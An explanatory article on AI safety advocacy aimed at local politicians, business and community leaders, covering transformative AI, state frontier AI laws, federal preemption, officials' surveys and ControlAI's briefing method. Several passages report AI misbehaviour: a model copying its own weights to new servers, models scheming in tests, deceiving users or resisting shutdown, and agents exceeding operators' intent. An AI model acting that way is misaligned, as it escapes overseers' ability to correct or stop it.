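# Advocacy to Local Politicians, Business Leaders and Community Leaders on Transformative AI

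## What is transformative AI, and why take it to local leaders?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing great harm. For most of its history, people in the field talked to one another, to AI companies and to national governments. Some now also approach local elected officials, business leaders and community leaders, whose authority covers a particular town, region, state or constituency. Typically, an advocate gives the leader a short briefing, then asks them to do something specific, such as sign a public statement or write to a national legislator. Advocates are betting that these leaders can change how governments treat AI companies, despite having almost no direct power over the companies themselves.

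### What counts as transformative

The term "transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and wanted a word for the kind of AI that should worry a funder most. He judged the agricultural and industrial revolutions to be the most significant developments in history, and called AI transformative if it brings about a transition comparable to or larger than either.

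That leaves a lot to judgment, so Karnofsky added a more detailed definition that AI can meet in any of three ways. It could do all the necessary work of human scientists, without human help, in developing another technology that then drives such a transition. It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, for roughly what human workers cost. Or a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main driver of such a transition.

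This definition concerns AI's effects on the world, while related terms describe what a system can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the wording Karnofsky took from Wikipedia, is a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human being can. Superintelligence, a term he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Either would probably be transformative, but a system could be transformative without being either. For example, one that could only read scientific papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments might speed up science enormously. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) finds an early version of this focus on effects in Herbert Simon, who in 1965 discussed, in purely economic terms, machines that could take over any human function in an organisation. A county executive can likewise plan for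 cheap automation of office work without holding any view about machine minds.

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, and stressed that any such forecast is uncertain. Open Philanthropy later called the view "very contentious" and published a note to clarify how large a change it meant, because other people use "transformative technologies" for much smaller things. Advocates face the same problem with business audiences, who hear "transformative" in software pitches.

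### Loss of control and misuse

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes similar wording from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, about humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts worked on, lists three conditions that would all have to be met: the system can undermine human control, it tends to do so, and somebody deploys it where it has the access to do harm.

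One laboratory study gives an idea of what this could look like. Researchers gave a model the opportunity to copy files to new servers, and it copied what they had presented to it as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If a system did this outside a laboratory, and could also rent computers and fend off attempts to remove it, switching off the original machine would not stop it. The experts considered the result rudimentary and concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The models they looked at could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing.

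Their evidence stops before December 2025, though. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) describes early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems are "an imminent concern", and adds that people might release such systems on purpose. This warning is about what may come soon and does not overturn the experts' conclusion, but an advocate who cites that conclusion to a city council should say how old the evidence is.

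Misuse is deliberate harmful use of AI by people. A fraudster who has an AI system write convincing messages from a victim's bank is misusing it, and the system is doing what its user wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats scams, fraud and blackmail with AI-generated content as well documented, although nobody has good data on how common they are. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers also use AI in cyberattacks. These harms affect particular local victims, such as a pensioner with savings or a hospital with vulnerable computers, so they are easier to raise with a local leader than loss of control, which isn't tied to any one place.

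### Who the advocates talk to, and what they are doing

Advocates sort local decision-makers into three audiences, mostly by the kind of power they have. Politicians vote on rules and budgets, and they can speak to colleagues in higher office. Business leaders choose which AI systems their firms buy and whom they hire, and politicians tend to return their calls. Community leaders, such as clergy, union officers and neighbourhood organisers, may have no formal power over AI, but people believe them. In the climate movement, the UK organisation Climate Outreach turns audience research into free messaging materials and trains trusted messengers (people who pass on a message to an audience that already trusts them) to use those materials. According to *Messages, frames and messengers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site where many people in AI safety write), AI safety has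 no equivalent organisation.

A meeting with a local leader can involve education, advocacy or lobbying. Explaining to a state senator how voice cloning works is education. Arguing that the state ought to make AI developers test their systems is advocacy, and asking the senator to vote for a particular bill is lobbying. The difference matters legally for American groups, because a charity with 501(c)(3) tax status may do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates. One such charity is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for over two decades. Its chief executive wrote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that this status somewhat limits its policy work, and that it cooperates with organisations that have more freedom to advocate.

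Education and advocacy overlap in practice. Wilson, also writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines AI outreach as informing and engaging the public about the risks of AI "with the goal of growing the AI safety movement". That goal is not improper, but a mayor who has agreed to an "educational" meeting may reasonably want to know about it.

### From expert work to public outreach

The AI safety field was quiet on purpose. The reasoning, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 article in the online AI publication Transformer, was that public and political attention might set off a race to build superintelligence, so a small number of capable people should solve the problem discreetly. This fear was reasonable, since Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* spread the warning widely but also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, now one of the leading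 companies in that race.

In Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky also worried that raising the profile of the risks could lead to distorted media coverage, and that this could lead to premature regulation. AI researchers who opposed the regulation might then become hostile to the whole subject. He thought some of the distortion had already happened.

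By 2023 the fear of starting a race had mostly faded, because the race was under way. MIRI is the clearest example of an organization that changed course. Its founders set it up in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. They dropped that assumption around 2003 and turned to making such systems safe. At the end of 2020 the institute's leadership judged that its latest research push had largely failed, and in 2023 it put policy and communications ahead of research. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* gives three reasons: new AI models were more impressive than some of the staff had expected, technical solutions looked less likely to arrive in time, and ordinary people and policymakers had responded to the argument more sensibly than MIRI had predicted.

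It also cites a single sentence. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and placed that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories at its release. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the best known of them:

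- the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic;
- Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Martin Hellman, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science;
- the writers of the standard textbooks on AI, along with professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia.

No leader from Meta signed. An advocate can use the list of signatories to show a sceptical council that the worry is not a fringe one. The statement is little help in deciding what to do about it, because it proposes no policy and names nobody to carry one out.

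Quiet work, or the "inside game", also had successes. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, from late 2025, credits it with a 2023 US executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. But the Trump administration rescinded the order, and the EU moved to dilute and delay its act. Researchers at Social Change Lab, who study protest movements, concluded in 2025 that most advocacy on AI had been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". In a survey around 2024, 17 prominent AI safety experts named overly theoretical argument and insularity as the field's main mistakes.

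New groups followed in 2025 and 2026, most of them aimed at the general public. One trains people who make online videos. *We should have focused on AI risk communication for public* announced another, a society for preparing the public for AI risks. Groups rooted in one city are rarer. An experienced organiser founded the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition in 2026, and its members include a student effective altruism chapter, a campus Democratic club and two unions of about 1,000 people each. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs a nonprofit on AI risk, told Transformer that the goal is "an army of surrogates who are regular people" and who talk to their own communities, though there are still very few of them.

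### The reasoning for going local

The argument has four steps. First, local leaders learn about transformative AI from someone they are willing to listen to. They then say something about it in public, in a resolution, a sermon or a letter to a senator. Other leaders and residents follow, because the subject now seems respectable, urgent or at least safe to raise. Finally, a higher level of government responds with rules that bind AI companies.

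There is some evidence for the first two steps, at least among national legislators. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that ControlAI, an advocacy group with a team of three on this work, persuaded over a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. The third step is supported mainly by an argument Katja Grace made in December 2022 in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Grace argued that people often coordinate without a treaty, although they tend to picture coordination on AI as a grand treaty that every party has an incentive to break. They make the same choice because they have the same reasons, or because those around them have made it. Widespread concern about AI might therefore produce "a wide crop of local regulation", similar from place to place although nobody organised it.

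The fourth step is the weakest. Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeds half the time once the one before it has succeeded. The whole chain then works one time in sixteen, which would be quite good for a few meetings' work, and an advocate who briefs a hundred leaders could expect about six successes. But failures at the last step are not independent, because a national government that decides against binding the AI companies turns down all hundred leaders at once, however well the briefings went. It can also override what states and cities have done themselves, which is called preemption.

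### The case against

The simplest objection is that local leaders are the wrong people to approach. Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few companies do it, and mainly national governments have the authority and expertise to supervise them. MIRI's own goal is an agreement among the world's major governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, and a town can't sign such an agreement. US states do pass AI laws, so the objection is weaker for state legislators, but it is strong for mayors. Time spent at city hall also leaves advocates less time for the few dozen officials who could act directly.

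Those officials are also under heavy pressure not to slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) ties roughly 40% of the stock market's value to AI and reports fear among US companies and policymakers that slowing down alone would give China the lead. Even many council resolutions seem unlikely to outweigh that pressure.

Grace used simple arithmetic in the AI Impacts essay to examine the fear of losing a race. Two players each decide whether to build a weapon. Building uses up 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Building is the better choice whatever the opponent does, because it yields 9 rather than 0 if the opponent holds back, and −1 rather than −10 if the opponent builds. Now add a 50% chance that any building destroys everything both players own. Building is still better against a player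 who builds (−6 on average, against −10), but it is now worse against a player who holds back (−1 on average, against 0). Each side should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. Grace made the numbers up, and if the risk of disaster is low enough, building is again better whatever the opponent does. Still, if the real situation is anything like the second game, visible public concern in both countries could matter because it changes what each government expects of the other, though one American city would add very little to that concern.

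Another criticism is about what happens if the outreach succeeds. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that a popular movement would try to address everyone's concerns and would drop its original concern, extinction risk. Popular causes, such as a moratorium on data centres, do not necessarily make good policy, and the field could lose its credibility as a source of expertise if a campaign is run badly. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the result. Both could be right, in which case the quality of the local work matters more than the amount.

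The objection about power is strongest for loss of control, where local leaders can do little except speak and hope that the remaining steps follow. They can do more about misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives society's ability to absorb AI-related shocks an important role in managing harm. Its measures include strengthening critical infrastructure and building institutions that can respond to new threats, and towns and counties own some of that infrastructure. The spread of models that anyone can download makes this work more pressing, since Axios describes them as moving advanced capabilities beyond the control of any single company or government. A water utility that learns how attackers use AI and repairs its systems accordingly is better off even if nobody in the capital hears about the briefing.

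## What can local officials decide about AI, and how much do they know?

Most of what towns and counties can do about AI falls under their ordinary powers. They can secure their water utilities' computers, decide how their own staff use AI, and decide what companies may build within their borders. They have almost no say in how companies develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. US states have some say, and three have used it since 2025.

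### Powers by level of government

| Level | What it can decide | Does this reach frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|
| US towns and counties | Land use for data centres, purchasing, police technology, rules for their own staff | Indirectly, by refusing a site or setting terms as a customer |
| US school and library boards | Which AI tools pupils, staff and visitors use, and what they learn about AI | Barely, as small customers |
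| US states | Most of the above through state law, plus legal duties on AI developers | Yes, in California, New York and Illinois |
| Devolved UK legislatures | Planning, schools and health services, and policing outside Wales | Probably not, because Westminster keeps most of the relevant law |

Control over land use is the local power that affects frontier AI most directly, because companies train and run their models in data centres. A county board can refuse to rezone a site, limit noise and water use, or withhold a tax break, and in some places residents decide by ballot measure. But because zoning law is about land, a board that turned down a data centre on the grounds that the models inside might escape human control would have a weak legal case, and the company could apply in another county. Refusals in many places at once might slow the growth of computing power, but they would affect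 a hospital's AI system as well as a frontier company's.

A city can also influence AI through purchasing. When it buys a chatbot for its website, the vendor has often built the chatbot on a frontier company's model. The city can write conditions into the contract, such as rules on residents' data or on who must report a failure and how fast, but the vendor may well refuse them because the city is a small customer.

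Local decisions about police technology matter a lot for privacy, but they hardly affect frontier AI because the systems involved are narrow tools that many firms can make. San Francisco's supervisors banned city agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, and any council with a police budget can debate a similar ban.

Most local AI policies cover the government's own use of AI, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which gives Boston, Santa Cruz County and Grove City as examples. The paper also mentions that Seattle's guidelines influenced Washington state law. Advocates hope for this kind of influence on higher levels of government, but this is only one example.

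Many local governments are too small to have an AI policy. Silva, Schwanke and Ruff (2026) report in *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* that nearly 90% of Pennsylvania's 2,555 municipalities have fewer than 10,000 residents. A municipality that small seldom employs anyone who could draft rules for AI, let alone check whether a vendor follows them.

In the UK, the Scottish Parliament and the Welsh Senedd can legislate on anything that is not reserved to Westminster. AI itself is not a reserved matter, but internet services, data protection, product safety and consumer protection are, and a law on AI developers would probably involve at least one of them. Northern Ireland's Assembly has a similar division of powers. All three legislatures can set rules for AI in schools and hospitals, and Scotland and Northern Ireland can also do so for their police. Westminster can still legislate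 on devolved matters, though by convention it normally asks for consent first. An advocate in Edinburgh or Cardiff therefore has good reason to ask for rules on public services or a public statement aimed at Westminster, but little reason to ask for a Scottish or Welsh version of California's law.

### How three states came to regulate AI developers

California tried first, with state senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047, which passed the legislature in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to guard against severe harms, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and that it might give the public a false sense of security about smaller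 models.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their final report in June 2025 emphasized transparency. Wiener promptly rewrote a more modest bill, SB 53, to fit the report, as MultiState recounts in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The California Governor's Office (2025) presented it as filling the gap left by the federal government and as "a model for the nation to follow".

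SB 53 mostly makes large developers put their safety practices in writing and stick to them. The legislative summary in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) lists the main duties:

- write, publish and carry out a framework for managing catastrophic risk;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models used inside the company;
- give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not retaliate against those who do.

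Developers and members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the same office. The law exempts these reports from California's public records act, so a city councillor can't get one with a records request.

New York and Illinois followed with laws so similar that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three a de facto national standard (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident could involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised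 model, or a model evading the control of its developer or user, so state legislators have already voted on loss of control.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office can fill in details without going back to the legislature, so its staff are worth briefing too.

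The three laws differ most on outside audits. SB 1047 included an audit requirement. An early draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the enacted version does not. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature passed an audit requirement but lost it during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Illinois kept its requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 2028, large developers there must pay independent auditors to check each year whether they follow their own frameworks.

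This history is the best evidence that local leaders have some power over AI companies. A few dozen state legislators can decide whether anyone outside a frontier company checks its safety claims. But the history doesn't show that briefings from advocates made the difference in Illinois. The penalties are also small: the maximum for a first violation in New York or Illinois is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. These laws also don't require a state official to approve a model before its release.

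They also take power away from cities. SB 53 overrides any local law adopted in 2025 or later that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois also reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, while New York's law has no such provision. A Californian city council therefore can't lawfully give advocates a binding ordinance on frontier safety, but it can still pass a resolution of support or set rules for the city's own use of AI.

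Most state activity on AI concerns subjects other than frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 legislators had retreated from earlier, broader bills but were still passing laws on children's use of chatbots and on AI in the workplace. Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, drew the most activity, with more than 100 bills in 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts laws on these or similar products that year in six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control. In 2025 only California and New York, both Democratic, had passed such laws. So a state legislator of either party may already have voted on AI, though probably on a bill to protect teenagers rather than one about frontier models.

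### The federal attempts at preemption

Congress can preempt state AI laws, as California preempted local ones. Supporters of preemption argue that the AI market is national and that fifty sets of rules would burden companies, especially small ones. The argument is fairly weak for frontier safety, where the three state laws nearly match and exempt small companies from their heaviest duties. It is stronger for subjects such as AI in hiring, where states have taken different approaches. Opponents reply that Congress has passed no comprehensive rules of its own, so overriding state laws would leave nothing in their place.

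In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republican lawmakers were trying again by that November, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The White House released a framework in March 2026. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws.

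None of these is a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the view of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to cancel state law. Legal pressure can still lead a state to change its own law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both went to court over the broad AI act that Colorado passed in 2024. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a weaker one based on notices to consumers. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason, since the law also had critics in Colorado.

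The more serious attempt is in Congress, where Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan have worked together on a bill. Their June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but also "net-negative as written" because it overrode so much state law.

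In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states and local governments from putting new frontier safety duties on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. In exchange, the bill would create stronger federal powers than any of those states has. Large developers would face annual audits, and the very largest would also need a licensed outside body to assess their safety continuously. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could choose to receive the companies' reports and sue over violations.

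The bill would keep most of the ordinary powers in place. It preserves laws that apply to everyone, rules for the organisations and people who use AI, protections for minors, and states' own purchasing and use of AI. A school district, for example, could still choose its software. But states would lose their authority over frontier developers, the power safety advocates care about most.

Even that may change. On 19 November Trahan published a new summary that calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. It isn't clear who would decide what counts as more protective.

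By late November 2026 Congress had not passed any of this. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and WilmerHale expects AI to be near the top of the agenda and state bills to increase sharply, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). But the president could still veto any federal law, as Londono stresses in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026). The state laws therefore stand for now, though nobody can promise a state legislator that a new one will last. Asking a mayor or state senator to write to Congress against losing those powers is one of the more natural requests, since officials of both parties tend to dislike being overruled.

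### What local officials thought in 2022 and 2023

The most detailed evidence on local officials' views comes from a survey by Hatz, Dreksler, Wei and Zhang, but it is now dated. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that polls officials for researchers, drew random samples of elected officials in counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. In spring 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, 524 officials completed the survey, and 504 did so a year later.

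The share of officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two survey waves, a statistically significant increase. Agreement rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Republicans may have been catching up, but the difference between the two parties' increases was not statistically significant. Because the two waves reached different people, we cannot tell from these figures whether any particular official changed their mind.

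The officials were gloomy about what AI would do between 2025 and 2050. Across both survey waves, 83% expected more surveillance in their community, while 48% expected fewer local jobs and 17% expected more. Majorities also expected more misinformation and weaker data security, although 62% thought AI would help American innovation. These opinions stayed about the same from one year to the next. Officials' views on AI policy seem to have changed more after ChatGPT's release than their expectations of AI's effects did.

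When asked about specific federal policies, 80% of officials favoured stricter data privacy rules, 76% favoured retraining for workers at risk of losing their jobs to automation, and 72% favoured regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Universal basic income was the only policy that a majority (58%) opposed. Hatz and colleagues showed each official five of the fifteen policies, so each percentage comes from about a third of the sample. That is still well over 300 people, enough to make the large majorities believable.

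In the figures that advocates like best, 52% of officials (54% elsewhere in the paper) felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. But 57% thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make such decisions in the next few years.

That last expectation is probably the most outdated. A county board considering a data-centre application is making a decision about AI, whether or not anyone there thinks of it that way. The survey also predates all three state frontier AI laws and AI agents that can do a day's skilled work. The officials who chose to answer may not have been typical, and the results don't directly cover state legislators.

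### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have asked a comparable sample the same questions since. Newer surveys are smaller or cover other topics, usually how governments use AI for office work.

The closest thing to an update on regulation is an anonymous poll of Ohio's state legislators in March 2026, described in Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Many of them used AI themselves, but 38% were undecided about whether the state government should use more of it, and 39% about whether students should use it for schoolwork. Among Democrats, 73% wanted the federal government to regulate AI and 7% wanted the states to. Among Republicans, 28% chose the federal government. Only 40 of Ohio's 132 legislators replied, and the Democratic percentages fit a group of fifteen people, so 73% probably means eleven of them. Still, the poll is a useful warning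 that a state legislator who agrees that AI needs rules may think somebody else should write them.

*How new issues become polarized*, a larger study by Schiff, covers 129 legislators in 44 states. It examines how partisanship develops in a new policy area, after early AI policymaking had seemed bipartisan. The journal received the manuscript in January 2025, so the legislators' answers are older than that and are best read as historical evidence.

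AI tools have spread through local governments faster than rules for them. ICMA, an association of city and county managers, reports in *AI Is Already in the Local Government Workplace* that a MissionSquare Research Institute survey of about 2,000 state and local government employees found many using AI in their daily work, often without formal direction. Croce and Siddiki, in *What Municipalities Really Want*, found much the same among 52 municipal leaders in New York State, many from rural towns and villages. The software vendor Tyler Technologies polled 109 public sector leaders, 54 of them municipal officials, and reports in *AI at the Local Level* that 67% named efficiency or automation as a top priority for the next 12 to 18 months. Tyler has an interest in that result because it sells automation, but short-staffed offices could also be expected to give that answer.

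These surveys cover employees and managers as much as elected officials, and they can't show whether support for regulation has risen or fallen since 2023. But they suggest that a town clerk being briefed on AI will probably ask whether staff may paste residents' letters into a chatbot. Advocates should have an answer ready, even if they came to discuss superintelligence.

### Does feeling uninformed mean wanting a briefing?

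For the 52% figure, Hatz and colleagues asked officials whether they agreed that they would feel adequately informed "if I had to make decisions about AI in my position". They did not ask whether officials wanted a briefing, or from whom, so the figure does not show demand for advocates' work. An official who does not expect to make such decisions could disagree with the statement and still be content with what they know.

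The officials with a practical reason to learn about AI are those who feel unprepared and expect a decision soon. At most about a third of the sample thought AI decisions likely, and the published totals don't show how many of these people also felt uninformed. The share of officials in both groups could be as high as about a third or, in principle, zero, since the 30% or so who expected decisions might be the same 30% who felt well informed.

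Officials who want to learn about AI may not want to learn from an advocacy group. They can ask their state's municipal league, a nearby university, their own lawyers or a vendor, and some of these will also help with a contract they are considering. An advocacy group wants officials to reach a particular conclusion. Its briefing isn't necessarily worse for that, and the group may know far more about loss of control than a municipal league does, but officials have reason to be more careful about accepting the briefing.

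Hatz and colleagues still conclude that officials need training, and people often don't ask for information because they don't know what they are missing. Many of the British parliamentarians who met with ControlAI did so despite knowing little about the subject. Those were national legislators, though, and the group's experience doesn't include those who declined to meet.

An inexpensive experiment would settle much of this. A municipal league and an advocacy group could each invite a random half of a sample of officials to the same one-hour briefing, then compare how many accept. If the advocacy group did nearly as well, that would be some evidence that the 52% reflects real demand. If officials accepted only the league's invitation, advocates would do better to train the league's staff.

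## How do groups brief politicians?

Many politicians will accept a briefing from a group they have never heard of if the group keeps asking. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence, knew nobody in the British Parliament when it began contacting politicians in late 2024. By 5 May 2026 it had collected signatures on a public statement from 125 members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the three devolved legislatures. The count comes from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that some of ControlAI's staff founded, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest.

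lgonza and the co-author outline the method in five steps: cold outreach, a briefing, a signature, a public statement by the politician, and action in Parliament. About three advisers did this work full time in the UK.

### Getting the meeting

At first the advisers looked for politicians already interested in AI. This was slow, so they began writing to everyone, and more people agreed to meet than they had expected. García Martínez, who leads the briefings, credits much of the success to following up (*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, 2025). A politician who ignores two emails may never have seen them, so the advisers kept writing politely until they got an answer. Nobody got angry, and some politicians thanked them for persisting. At the end of each meeting, the advisers asked whether a colleague might be interested, and asked for an introduction if that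 colleague was hard to reach.

Politicians have very little help with a subject like AI. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems. A member of a devolved legislature usually has two to four, and some peers have none. Around 80 to 85% of the politicians García Martínez had met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks such as drafting a speech. Several said that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that hearing about the risks was refreshing. Many town councillors also have no staff, so an advocate who is patient might do equally well with them, but there are no comparable figures for councillors.

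The politician attended 126 of García Martínez's first 140 British briefings in person. In the US, briefings are more often with an aide. Over about nine months, ControlAI's American staff, equivalent to little more than one full-time person, briefed 18 members of Congress and aides at more than 90 congressional offices.

### What happens in the 45 minutes

The briefing lasts about 45 minutes and begins with the list of people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. According to García Martínez, an adviser who opens by saying that AI could wipe out humanity has to prove it at once, without any particular authority on the subject. The adviser can instead say that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called this risk a global priority, and hand over the list for the politician to read. The adviser then asks what is worrying these people, which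 leads to how companies make AI. Some advocates think extinction is the wrong place to start.

This part of the briefing rests on the slogan "grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line and know broadly how it works. A modern AI system is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that a training program adjusts until the system does well on huge amounts of data. The developers choose the data and the training program, but they don't write the system's abilities, and they can learn little from the numbers about why it behaves as it does. So when a model deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to do so. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn this. The slogan is a fair summary, but it leaves out how much companies deliberately shape a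 model's behaviour, and that researchers can trace some of what happens inside one.

Groups then compare AI with other dangerous technologies. Engineers have to show that a bridge will bear several times its expected load, and drug companies have to put a new medicine through several phases of trials before they can sell it. García Martínez sets out the argument formally: AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors, those sectors have to meet strict safety standards, and therefore AI should too.

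Few politicians will dispute that bridges need standards, but they could more easily question whether AI is like a bridge. A bridge has an expected load and a drug has a stated use, while a general-purpose AI system has neither, and there is no agreed test for whether a future system would escape control. These differences may be a reason for more caution, but they mean that legislators can't simply copy the rules for bridges. The comparison is also a better argument for testing before release than for the ban that ControlAI ultimately wants.

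The advisers bring evidence too. On loss of control, they cite a 2024 study by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The study found that leading models could scheme in test scenarios. On public support, they cite YouGov polling that ControlAI helped to organise, in which 79% of respondents wanted a UK regulator for AI and 87% wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. They also carry recent newspaper articles, which politicians often ask to keep.

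The advisers keep about four fifths of the pitch the same from one meeting to the next and use the rest to try new examples. They leave out most of the technical detail, because a politician who signs something will have to explain it to colleagues and constituents in their own words. They also give every party the same message. García Martínez found that a politician's background, such as having studied computer science, affected a meeting more than their party did.

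### Replies to objections

Some politicians suspect that company bosses exaggerate the dangers of AI to attract investment. The advisers reply that many of the people giving warnings are scientists who aren't seeking investment. They add that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak out, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. This is good evidence that the worry is sincere, though it could still be mistaken.

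Others doubt that AI is powerful enough to matter. One aide told García Martínez that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" That objection is much easier to answer than it was in 2025, because British advocates can now quote a minister instead of having to describe an experiment. In September 2026 the UK's AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told the Commons about several cases that summer in which AI agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute had all reported incidents.

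A few objections come from assumptions people don't usually state. One parliamentarian thought a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks, and García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm. Some people think an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme, but it would only need to work out that its developer's intended strategy isn't the best way to reach its goals. Others despair because governments haven't even managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. The advisers agree, and say this is why the rules have to come before the technology.

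Members of the House of Lords raised harder objections when they debated an international moratorium on superintelligence on 29 January 2026 (Hansard, 2026). Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. Baroness Neville-Jones considered it highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the US under President Trump would probably obstruct it. Lord Markham feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence first if the West held back. This is unlikely while leading systems are so expensive to develop, but it becomes more plausible as costs fall.

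Supporters of a moratorium pointed to earlier treaties. Lord Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and said every country had signed it within two years, but it took until 2009 for every country to join. The treaty is still an encouraging example, but an advocate who repeats the two-year claim to a well-informed official will lose some credibility.

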